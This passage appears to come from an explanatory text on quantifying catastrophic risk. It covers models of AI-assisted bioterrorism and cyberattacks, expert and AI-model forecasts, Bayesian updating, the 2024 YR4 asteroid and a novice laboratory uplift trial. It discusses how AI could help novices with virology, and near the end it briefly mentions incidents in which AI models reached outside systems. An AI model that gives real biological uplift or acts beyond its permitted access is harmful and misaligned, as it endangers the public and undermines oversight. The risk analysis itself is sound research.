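The last row adds up to about 0.008 attacks a year without AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti thinks about 20% of attacks would grow into an epidemic, so the yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because he ran the calculation 100,000 times while varying the factors within a range.

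In this calculation, AI also changes who carries out most of the attacks. People with laboratory PhDs account for about three-quarters of attacks without AI, while science and engineering graduates account for 60% with it, mostly because there are so many of them.

Some of these factors have much better evidence than others. Righetti takes the number of people who earn each kind of degree from American records and scales it up to the world. To estimate how long an attacker would keep trying, he used past terrorist plots and a survey of experts, then compared the results with how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. His 20% estimate of the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is the product of three rough judgments (40% × 50% × 80%, or 16%, which he rounds up) and draws heavily on private conversations. He thinks the evidence on how many people would attempt an attack is among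 the weakest in the model.

A laboratory trial could measure only one of the five AI-related changes in the table, the rise in graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%. On its own, that change raises the yearly probability to about 0.5%. Raising laboratory success for the other two groups as well brings it to 0.7%. The rest of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that twice as many graduates and other people would try if they knew AI had improved their chances. About two-thirds of the total increase depends on changes that the trial would not measure.

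### From 0.15% to thousands of deaths

Righetti puts the average toll of such an epidemic at about 2.5 million deaths, based mainly on natural epidemics. A yearly probability of 0.15% then gives

0.0015 × 2,500,000 = 3,750 expected deaths a year.

His own figure is lower, at about 2,000, and rises to 14,000 with AI. It seems to be lower because he reports the median of his simulations, while a few extremely deadly epidemics raise the average.

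An expected 2,000 deaths a year is an average over many years. In the model without AI, an epidemic happens about once in 670 years, and nobody dies in the other years. The average is useful for comparing this risk with others, such as road accidents, or for deciding how much to spend on preventing it. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths at roughly $100 billion a year, using an American government figure of about $8.75 million for each life.

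He also considers AI that helps an attacker find a more dangerous virus. This raises the yearly probability only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, because he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people on average. A reader who saw only the probabilities would miss most of that change.

Righetti's 90% intervals for the first AI scenario are very wide, from 0.15% to nearly 13% for the annual probability and from about 1,000 to 305,000 for expected deaths. He suggests treating these figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk because they cover only lone attackers using one kind of weapon.

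### Two versions of one result

GovAI's website summary, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, states that Righetti expects a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, equivalent to about 10,000 deaths or $120 billion. But in the full report, those percentages are the median estimates of 11 reviewers, and Righetti's own are 0.15% and 1.0%.

The website summary probably describes an earlier draft. Its figures can't simply be the reviewers' results, because the reviewers' median estimates of expected deaths rose by only 6,000, from 2,000 to 8,000. The summary's figures also imply a value of $12 million per life, higher than the value in the full report. The right figures to cite for Righetti's estimate are 0.15% and 1.0%.

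The reviewers were six experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Their medians were close to Righetti's, but they had read a draft containing his reasoning, which may have drawn their answers towards his. Some of their individual ranges did not overlap. The six experts' median estimate of the risk tripled from 0.2% to 0.6% when they accounted for AI, whereas Righetti's rose sevenfold.

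### Nine models of cyberattack

Cyberattacks are much more common than biological attacks, so researchers have more cases to count. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. This gives the expected economic loss per year.

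They first estimated these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, based on records of past attacks and expert review. To account for AI use, they relied on two standard tests of a model's hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts judged, for example, how much more likely an attack would be to succeed if the attacker had a model that could solve a test problem of a given difficulty. The test scores don't measure this directly, so the link between the scores and real attacks is an expert opinion.

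Nine human experts made these judgments for only one of the nine models. They gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked the resulting uplift values for implausible ones.

The simulated and human experts gave similar estimates of probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often predicted much less uplift. They also gave narrower ranges, especially for more capable AI. The human experts disagreed most about those cases, so the simulated experts were probably overconfident.

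Each expert gave a range for each factor, and the researchers combined these ranges by drawing random values from them many times. The resulting intervals cover the experts' uncertainty about the numbers in the model, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure, that the two hacking tests are poor guides to real attacks, or that criminals will invent a tenth kind of attack. Adding more simulated experts will not widen the intervals if they all share a mistaken belief.

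In seven of the nine models, AI at the level available during the study increased the expected harm. The increase came from more attacks in some models and from more successful or damaging attacks in others. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They consider comparisons within and between the models more informative, for instance to see which stages of an attack defenders should work on first.

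### One forecast, four descriptions

Another way to estimate the risk is to ask experts for the final probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

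There are several accurate ways to describe this change.

| Description | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|
| Five times as likely | Whether the risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% or from 10% to 50% |
| 1.2 percentage points higher | Whether the risk multiplied or hardly changed in proportion, as from 50% to 51.2% |
| 98.5% safe | That the figure would otherwise be 99.7%, and how many people could die |
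| 14% instead of 3% over ten years | That the experts were estimating the risk for a single year |

The ten-year figures come from 1 − (1 − 0.015)^10 and 1 − (1 − 0.003)^10. They are correct only if the risk stays the same every year, which is unlikely if AI keeps improving or governments add safeguards. They are still useful to someone planning a vaccine stockpile that has to last a decade. "98.5% safe" is the worst of the four, because the other 1.5% covers only one kind of disaster, and a year with an epidemic that killed 90,000 people would count as safe.

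None of the descriptions shows that 1.5% is a conditional forecast or that it covers epidemics in which AI played no part. The extra 1.2 points also may not all be due to the capability in question. If AI passes a hard virology test, it has probably advanced in other ways too, and the experts may have taken that into account.

The 0.3% estimate depends partly on how likely the experts thought AI was to pass the test. An expert who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes can't think AI has more than a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. (Group medians don't have to follow this rule exactly.) Most participants expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports in its abstract that a follow-up test found AI had already reached it. A reader who takes 0.3% as the experts' view of the present is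 therefore using a number based partly on a mistaken belief about what AI could do.

Replacing it with 1.5% isn't quite right either. In a separate scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The best figure depends on which of these safeguards exist. (Forecasters have since revised their estimates after a laboratory trial with novices.)

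These numbers look broadly similar to Righetti's, although he counts smaller epidemics and only lone attackers. The similarity is weak evidence that they are right, because he used answers from the same 46 experts and 22 superforecasters to build his model.

### Why one survey gives 0.3% and another 12%

In 2026, two groups published estimates of AI catastrophe by 2030 that differed by a factor of 40. The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts put the probability at 0.3%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the other estimate, from a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's definition of catastrophe, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the 0.3% figure.

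| | Institute's panel | Saeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "catastrophe" | More than 10% of people alive die within five years | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy |
| Cause | AI in general | One type of AI risk at a time |
| Assumption | No particular scenario | Companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions |
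| How experts answered | Probability of the event | Probabilities spread over five levels of harm |
| Figure reported | Median | Mean |
| Result by 2030 | 0.3% | 12% for AI's dangerous capabilities, and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks |

The definitions differ enormously. The Institute's panel used a threshold of ten per cent of the world's population, about 800 million people, and no financial loss would count. In the other survey, a $100 billion loss with no deaths could count.

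The Institute also asked its panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. If it did happen, they gave about a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 15%. The panel's estimates therefore range from 0.3% under one definition to about 15% under another, a fiftyfold difference, which is larger than the gap between the two surveys.

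This calculation is rough because it multiplies two medians and because killing 50 people is much easier than killing a million. But the financial threshold is the one Saeri and colleagues used, and the result suggests that differences in definition could explain most of the gap, perhaps all. Saeri and colleagues also attribute lower estimates from earlier forecasting tournaments to stricter definitions.

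Other differences probably contribute. A mean can be much higher than a median if a few people give high estimates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, one question about human extinction or similarly permanent loss of control had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. If the answers to Saeri and colleagues' questions were similarly skewed, reporting means could have tripled their result.

The answer format may also have raised the estimated chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to divide their probability among five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Someone with no idea would put 20% on each level, and an unsure expert may leave a few per cent on the top one to be safe. Even with precautions in place, all 24 risks had at least a 5% estimated chance of catastrophe. This may reflect the experts' sincere judgment of every risk, but we would also expect it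 if they were reluctant to leave a level nearly empty. An experiment that gave some experts the five levels and others a single question would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Assumptions about the future matter less than the definition, but they can change the result several times over. Without the extra precautions, Saeri and colleagues' estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. The Institute's panel gave 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The Institute's estimates are lower even though its question covers AI in general, which should produce a higher probability than a question about one type of risk.

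Added together, the rough figures for these effects more than explain the gap, so the effects can't all be that large. There is no good way to tell how much of the gap each one explains. The difference between 0.3% and 12% is therefore poor evidence that the two groups of experts disagree.

Reporters drew three different numbers from the survey. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one in five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do damage on a scale that "could kill millions". That figure matches the estimate without extra precautions, and the description leaves out the financial and political harms that the survey also counted as catastrophic. MIT News quotes another Axios article that gave 12% and mentioned the precautions in brackets. CFO Dive reported 10%, apparently based on the researchers' statement that some risks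 exceeded 10%.

Adding up the 24 probabilities would also be a mistake. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. A single disaster could count under several headings, such as dangerous capabilities and weapons.

### How the question changes the forecast

The largest known effect of question format on these forecasts appeared among members of the public. As part of a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 American college graduates. Their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people examples of low-probability events and asked for odds instead of a percentage. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell to about 1 in 15 million.

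That is about 750,000 times lower. The researchers introduced the examples and the odds together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. On a percentage scale, many people may treat 1% as the smallest sensible answer, even for something they think almost certainly won't happen. Examples such as rare accidents show them how much smaller a probability can be. But examples can also pull people's answers down towards the numbers they have just seen, so the lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate.

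In a discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an Institute employee wrote that the staff were surprised by how much the format affected estimates. They thought the effect would be smaller among experts, who had mostly formed views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another participant agreed but replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge, because changing experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000 would matter more than any disagreement between the surveys.

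Some evidence suggests that AI experts, like the clinicians who gave different probabilities on different scales, are affected by how a question is asked, although it is unclear by how much. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers asked some AI specialists how likely a milestone was by a given year, and others by which year it would have a given probability. Both formats measure the same belief, but the answers differed, and the researchers found such effects in all their prediction questions. They averaged the two sets of answers, but this doesn't show which set people should believe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey that used both formats again, and it warns that framing can greatly influence answers.

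Who is asked also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard University with the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience's median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was around 50% before the event, compared with the researchers' 5%. The gap may partly reflect the audience's choice to attend an event about AI risk, but its members also saw a slightly different question, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later.

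Specialists can also decline to take part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to answer the 2023 survey because he thought many questions assumed that AI threatened humanity's existence. About 20,000 researchers received invitations and 2,778 (14%) took part. If people who find the questions absurd are more likely to refuse, the published estimates will be too high. But people who worry about AI might also have been too busy to reply, so the low response rate doesn't by itself show which way the answers are biased.

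### Asking the models

In September 2026 the Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook, takes the median of forecasts from GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. It uses the expert panel's definition of a catastrophe, an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Median of the four models | Expert panel |
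|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By the end of 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

In the models' forecasts, nearly all of the risk before 2031 comes after the first year. This makes sense if the models predict that AI will become much more dangerous, but they might also just give tiny numbers for short periods. Each model's forecast for 2030 typically rose by about 40% under the assumption that AI would advance faster over the next six months than the model had predicted.

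The Institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is good evidence that models can forecast the kinds of events in the benchmark, but researchers can score a forecast only after they know the outcome, so nobody can yet score one about a catastrophe in 2050. The models were also trained on a great deal of human writing about AI risk, including published forecasts, so they aren't an independent check on human opinion.

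For 2050, the four forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. A single median of 6% hides this disagreement, and the second decimal place in 0.47% suggests more accuracy than anyone could have. The models' errors don't seem to have a consistent direction. They predicted more risk than the Institute's human experts, while the simulated experts in the SaferAI study usually predicted less harm than the human ones.

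### Are the numbers too precise?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They pointed out that there are no similar past events to base an estimate on, and no tested theory from which to calculate one. Forecasters must therefore rely on their own judgment, and stating that judgment as a number can make it look like a measurement.

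This criticism applies somewhat less to misuse estimates. Researchers can count biology graduates and past epidemics, and they can test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. But the final probability still depends on factors they have hardly any data on, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic.

Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens would not help much either. The chance of ten years without one would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 86% if it were 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would be only weak evidence about which estimate was right, and the AI models would have changed by then.

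Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, discusses how hard it is to predict such unlikely events in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He defends asking for probabilities because people find it much harder to discuss their policy disagreements without them. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that experts can find exactly where they disagree by using numbers, but not by using a word such as "low".

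Righetti's model supports this reply. A critic who doubts that AI would persuade more people to attempt an attack can leave that factor unchanged and get about 0.7% a year instead of 1.1%. A critic who thinks only 5% of attacks would become epidemics can divide the result by four. The two critics may still disagree, but each can see what evidence would change the other's mind. Righetti has put an interactive version of the model online for this purpose.

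This is a better reason to publish the calculation than to trust the answer. A regulator who would accept a risk of up to 1% a year can't tell from a range of 0.15% to nearly 13% whether a model is acceptable. The proportional change that AI makes to a risk is often easier to estimate than the risk itself, because some errors cancel out. If only a tenth as many people would try as Righetti thinks, his probabilities with and without AI both fall by a factor of ten, but AI still makes an epidemic seven times as likely. Even that ratio is uncertain, since the median estimates of his six expert reviewers implied only a threefold increase.

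Forecasters can also include predictions that people can soon check. The Institute's panel expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Accurate forecasts of these losses would give readers some reason to trust the panel on cybercrime, but much less reason to trust it on a kind of epidemic that has never happened.

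## How estimates change after new evidence, and after an event

Anyone who has an estimate of a rare harm and then learns something new has to decide how far to move it. The calculation for this is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds. A 1% chance of a serious offence is the same as odds of 1 to 99, or one person who will offend for every 99 who won't. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

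where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the harm will occur than if it will not. The imaginary risk tool in the earlier example flags 70% of future offenders and 10% of everyone else, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 7. It moves the odds from 1 to 99 to 7 to 99, and 7 out of 106 is 6.6%, the same answer as counting people in the table. The absence of a flag is evidence too. Its likelihood ratio is 30% ÷ 90%, or one-third, which lowers the risk to 0.34%.

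If a second tool with the same error rates also flags the man, how much his estimated risk changes depends on whether the two tools make their mistakes independently. Two tools that use the same criminal record will often be wrong about the same people. Among the people the first tool flagged, the overlapping tool in the table also flags 90% of the offenders and 60% of the harmless people.

| Evidence about the man | Likelihood ratio of the latest item | Odds | Probability |
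|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | – | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One flag | 7 | 7 to 99 | 6.6% |
| A second flag from an independent tool | 7 | 49 to 99 | 33% |
| A second flag from an overlapping tool | 1.5 | 10.5 to 99 | 9.6% |
| A second flag from a tool that copies the first | 1 | 7 to 99 | 6.6% |

An expert who treats the overlapping tool as independent will tell the court 33% when the right answer is 9.6%. Evaluators can also count evidence twice through their choice of starting point. For example, an evaluator might use the Static-99R's high-risk column because officials had already singled the man out as impulsive, and then raise the figure again because he is impulsive.

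### When an expert adjusts the score

Many evaluators calculate an actuarial score and then raise or lower it using their own judgment, which is called adjusted actuarial assessment. The argument for adjusting is that a fixed list of factors will miss unusual facts, such as a serious threat against a particular person. Scurich and Krauss (2013), in *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors’ Decisions*, note that human adjustments make weather forecasts more accurate. But in a study of 100 real risk assessments, evaluators adjusted nearly a third of the scores and made the predictions worse. They tended to raise the scores of people who reoffended less and lower the scores of people who reoffended more. One likely reason for the difference is that weather forecasters learn the next day whether an adjustment helped, while evaluators may never find out.

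Scurich and Krauss reviewed published appeals in sexual offender commitment cases and found that experts almost always adjusted the actuarial risk score, and always upwards. To see how this affects a jury, they gave 362 Americans a summary of a case in which the state wanted to confine a 37-year-old man who was nearing the end of a ten-year sentence for molesting his young daughter and stepdaughter. Participants read an actuarial result of low or high risk, a psychologist's clinical opinion of low or high risk, both, or neither. The psychologist considered exactly the same factors as the actuarial tool and gave no reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it.

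| Share voting to commit | No actuarial result | Actuarial result: low | Actuarial result: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical opinion | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Clinical opinion: low | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| Clinical opinion: high | 87% | 85% | 92% |

When the psychologist moved a low result up to high, 85% of people voted to commit, compared with 59% when he agreed the risk was low. When he moved a high result down to low, the share did not change significantly (88% compared with 92%).

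An unexplained opinion based on the same factors should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Yet the psychologist's opinion seems to have moved people who had read a low actuarial result, whether he agreed with it or not. Of those who read that result alone, 78% voted to commit. The share was 7 points higher, at 85%, when the psychologist disagreed, and 19 points lower, at 59%, when he agreed. Much of the gap between those two groups may therefore come from the reassurance of hearing "low" twice. Each group had only about 40 people, so none of these individual figures is precise.

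Both groups that read conflicting assessments voted much like the group that read none. The two opinions may have cancelled out, leaving people to judge by the man's crimes. If so, a defence lawyer gains little from an expert who lowers a high score, but a prosecutor can undo a low score with an expert who simply disagrees with it.

After voting, people rated the assessment from 0 to 10 on ten questions, such as how accurate and how scientific it was. Those who had voted to commit the man found it highly acceptable when it indicated high risk and considerably less acceptable when it indicated low risk, although the method was identical. Those who had voted for release rated it about the same either way, but this comparison included only about 40 of them.

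Scurich and Krauss see this as motivated reasoning, in which people credit evidence that supports the result they want. Some of it could also be ordinary inference. A person who already has strong reasons to think a man is dangerous should doubt a tool that rates him low-risk, just as someone whose thermometer reads 10°C in a heatwave should doubt the thermometer. But this doubt is reasonable only if the earlier reasons are strong, and apart from the risk assessments, the summary told people little about the man beyond his past crimes and a personality disorder. Since people gave their ratings after their verdicts, the experiment can't separate doubt about the tool from a wish to justify the vote. It would help to ask for the ratings before people learn whether the result is high or low.

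### An asteroid that became more threatening before it became harmless

New evidence can change an estimate a great deal while the thing it describes stays the same. The asteroid 2024 YR4, which is about 60 metres wide, stayed on one course over the weeks that astronomers repeatedly changed their estimate of the chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives the agency's figures.

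| February 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| Early in the month | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| Late in the month | 0.004% |

The 3.1% was the highest probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. The European Space Agency, which does its own calculations, reached a peak of 2.8% on the same day. ESA (2025) explained at the time that the rise was expected as the orbit became better known. Early observations leave a wide region where the asteroid might be on the critical date, and the Earth takes up a small part of it. As the region shrinks, the Earth fills a larger share, so the probability goes up. If further observations show that the Earth is outside the region, the probability quickly drops to zero.

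A simplified version shows why a rising estimate is no reason to expect another rise. Suppose the Earth fills 2% of the region, and the next observation will cut the region in half. There is about a 50% chance that the Earth will be in the remaining half, where it will fill 4%, and about a 50% chance that it won't, in which case the estimate will fall to zero. The average of 4% and zero is 2%, the original estimate. The same holds for any estimate that already takes all the evidence into account, because if forecasters expect an estimate to rise on average, they should raise it now.

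The estimated chance of the asteroid hitting the Moon followed the same pattern more slowly. NASA's estimate rose from 0.8% to 1.7% during February 2025, as the risk to the Earth disappeared. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in May 2025 raised the probability from 3.8% to 4.3%, according to *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, a 2025 paper on a possible lunar impact. Astronomers used the telescope again in February 2026, and *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) puts the closest approach at 22,900 km from the Moon, give or take 800 km.

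ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall of the estimated impact probability as a well understood pattern. Readers who knew this could have taken the record 3.1% calmly, since about 97 of every 100 such alarms should end with a miss. Without that knowledge, they might well have expected the figure to double again because it had doubled in three weeks.

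Other estimates change because the risk itself has changed. If engineers had sent a spacecraft to push the asteroid aside, they would have changed its course as well as the estimate. A former patient becomes more likely to be violent if he starts drinking again, and an AI model becomes less likely to give dangerous help if the company adds a working filter. In such cases the old estimate may have been right when it was made.

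Readers need to know why an estimate changed because the reason affects how they should judge past risk. When Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", it cited what it had learned from the cybersecurity incidents. If the old rating was too low because the company lacked that information, the models it had already released were probably riskier than it had thought. If the rating had risen only because a new model was more capable, the rise would give no reason to think the older models were riskier than the company had thought.

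### 153 novices in a laboratory

One of the more expensive attempts to correct a belief about AI risk took place in the summer of 2025. Most evidence that language models could help someone make a virus came from written tests, so researchers at Active Site, a non-profit organisation, put people in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. (One of the two senior authors was Luca Righetti, who built the model of lone attackers.)

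The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Nobody gave them a protocol or showed them how to use the equipment, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

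| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The difference was not statistically significant, but this isn't enough to conclude that AI doesn't help. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

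Other measures suggest that the language models gave some help. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined results from all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

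The participants' experience may explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with language models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that the models would have helped.

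### What the forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict wet lab skill uplift before anyone knew the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median forecasts with what happened.

| Completing all three core tasks | With language models | Internet only |
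|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial was large enough to contradict the overall forecast, though not to rule out a doubling. If the true success rate with language models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have been expected to finish, but only four did. The forecasters also expected a gain of 15 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the actual difference runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher.

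Superforecasters' estimates were closest to the two success rates and virologists' were furthest away, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for a beginner. But the virologists' medians imply that language models would multiply the success rate by about 1.33, close to the 1.42 from the combined analysis, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and Parry and colleagues warn against firm conclusions from a single result.

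The forecasters had also estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Was that revision reasonable?

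A fall of 0.1 percentage points may be a large response, even from people who had just overestimated a result fivefold, because the trial concerned only one route to an outbreak. Trained scientists, governments and laboratory accidents could also cause one, and novices failing to assemble DNA is hardly evidence about them. If a forecaster's 0.3% consisted of 0.2% from those other sources and 0.1% from novices with AI, halving the risk from novices would bring the total down to 0.25%. The total would reach 0.2% only if the forecaster decided that novices with AI posed no risk in 2028, which a trial of models from mid-2025 can't show.

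A larger fall would make sense for someone who had thought novices posed most of the danger. The internet-only result also matters, because beginners without AI did worse than forecasters had expected too. Someone who had predicted the result correctly should have kept their old estimate. Yet the median estimate of the 15 forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, a bigger proportional drop than in the whole group. This is odd if surprise at the result caused the revisions, although a median of 15 estimates can move a lot when one or two people change their minds. Some forecasters may also have revised their estimates because they saw other people's forecasts.

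So a modest reduction seems reasonable as a response to the trial, but the 0.2% estimate is provisional because the models have changed since. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, suggests from such results that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. It also cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. A novice may still fail to carry out accurate instructions, but wrong instructions were one of the main obstacles in the 2025 trial.

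(Both works describe the novices with language models as 4.16 times more accurate. That figure is a ratio of odds. Going from 5% to 17% makes a correct answer about three and a half times as likely.)

The best test would be to repeat the laboratory trial with current models. The forecasters expect 7% of people with language models to succeed if researchers repeat it in 2026, and 11% in 2030. In a trial of the same size, 7% would mean about five successes instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Forecasters in this field have also recently erred in the other direction. Most participants in the institute's 2025 study expected AI to match a team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but it had already done so.

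The institute also asked people how different results would change their forecasts. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Answering in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, and a regulator could use the answers to decide whether another trial is worth paying for.

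### How little a quiet year teaches

Waiting for an outbreak is a much slower way to find out who is right. One forecaster might put the yearly risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, the experts' figure in 2025 for a world with more capable AI. A year without an outbreak has a probability of 99.7% on the first view and 98.5% on the second. It therefore favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 0.997 ÷ 0.985, or about 1.012. For the quiet years to favour it by a factor of ten, their number n has to satisfy

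(0.997 ÷ 0.985)^n = 10, so n = ln 10 ÷ ln(0.997 ÷ 0.985) ≈ 190.

An outbreak is five times as probable if the higher figure is right (1.5% ÷ 0.3%), so one outbreak multiplies the odds in favour of that figure by five. This offsets the evidence from about 133 years without an outbreak. The next table shows how the estimate changes for someone who starts out thinking the two figures are equally likely.

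| What happens | Odds of 1.5% against 0.3% | Belief that 1.5% is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 quiet years | 0.89 to 1 | 47% |
| 50 quiet years | 0.55 to 1 | 35% |
| 190 quiet years | 0.1 to 1 | 9% |
| An outbreak in the first year | 5 to 1 | 83% |

Several years without a catastrophe give an official almost no evidence that the warnings were exaggerated. An outbreak should also raise estimates by less than many people would probably feel it should. The average estimate of the person in the table rises from 0.9% a year to 1.3% after an outbreak. It would rise much more for somebody who had also allowed for a yearly risk of 10%, because an outbreak would be most likely if that were the true risk.

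These sums assume a constant yearly risk, although AI will change long before 190 years have passed.

Forecasters can learn faster from events that are less serious and more common. If serious attempts were 20 times as frequent as outbreaks, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would be 6% under one view and 30% under the other, and about eight years without an attempt would favour the lower figure by a factor of ten. This only works if the ratio of attempts to outbreaks is known, and if the authorities detect and report attempts. Forecasters can also learn faster from Anthropic's incidents, in which models reached outside systems without causing a disaster.

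### Judging an estimate after the event

After a disaster, people tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who had learned how the war ended gave that ending a higher probability than those who hadn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

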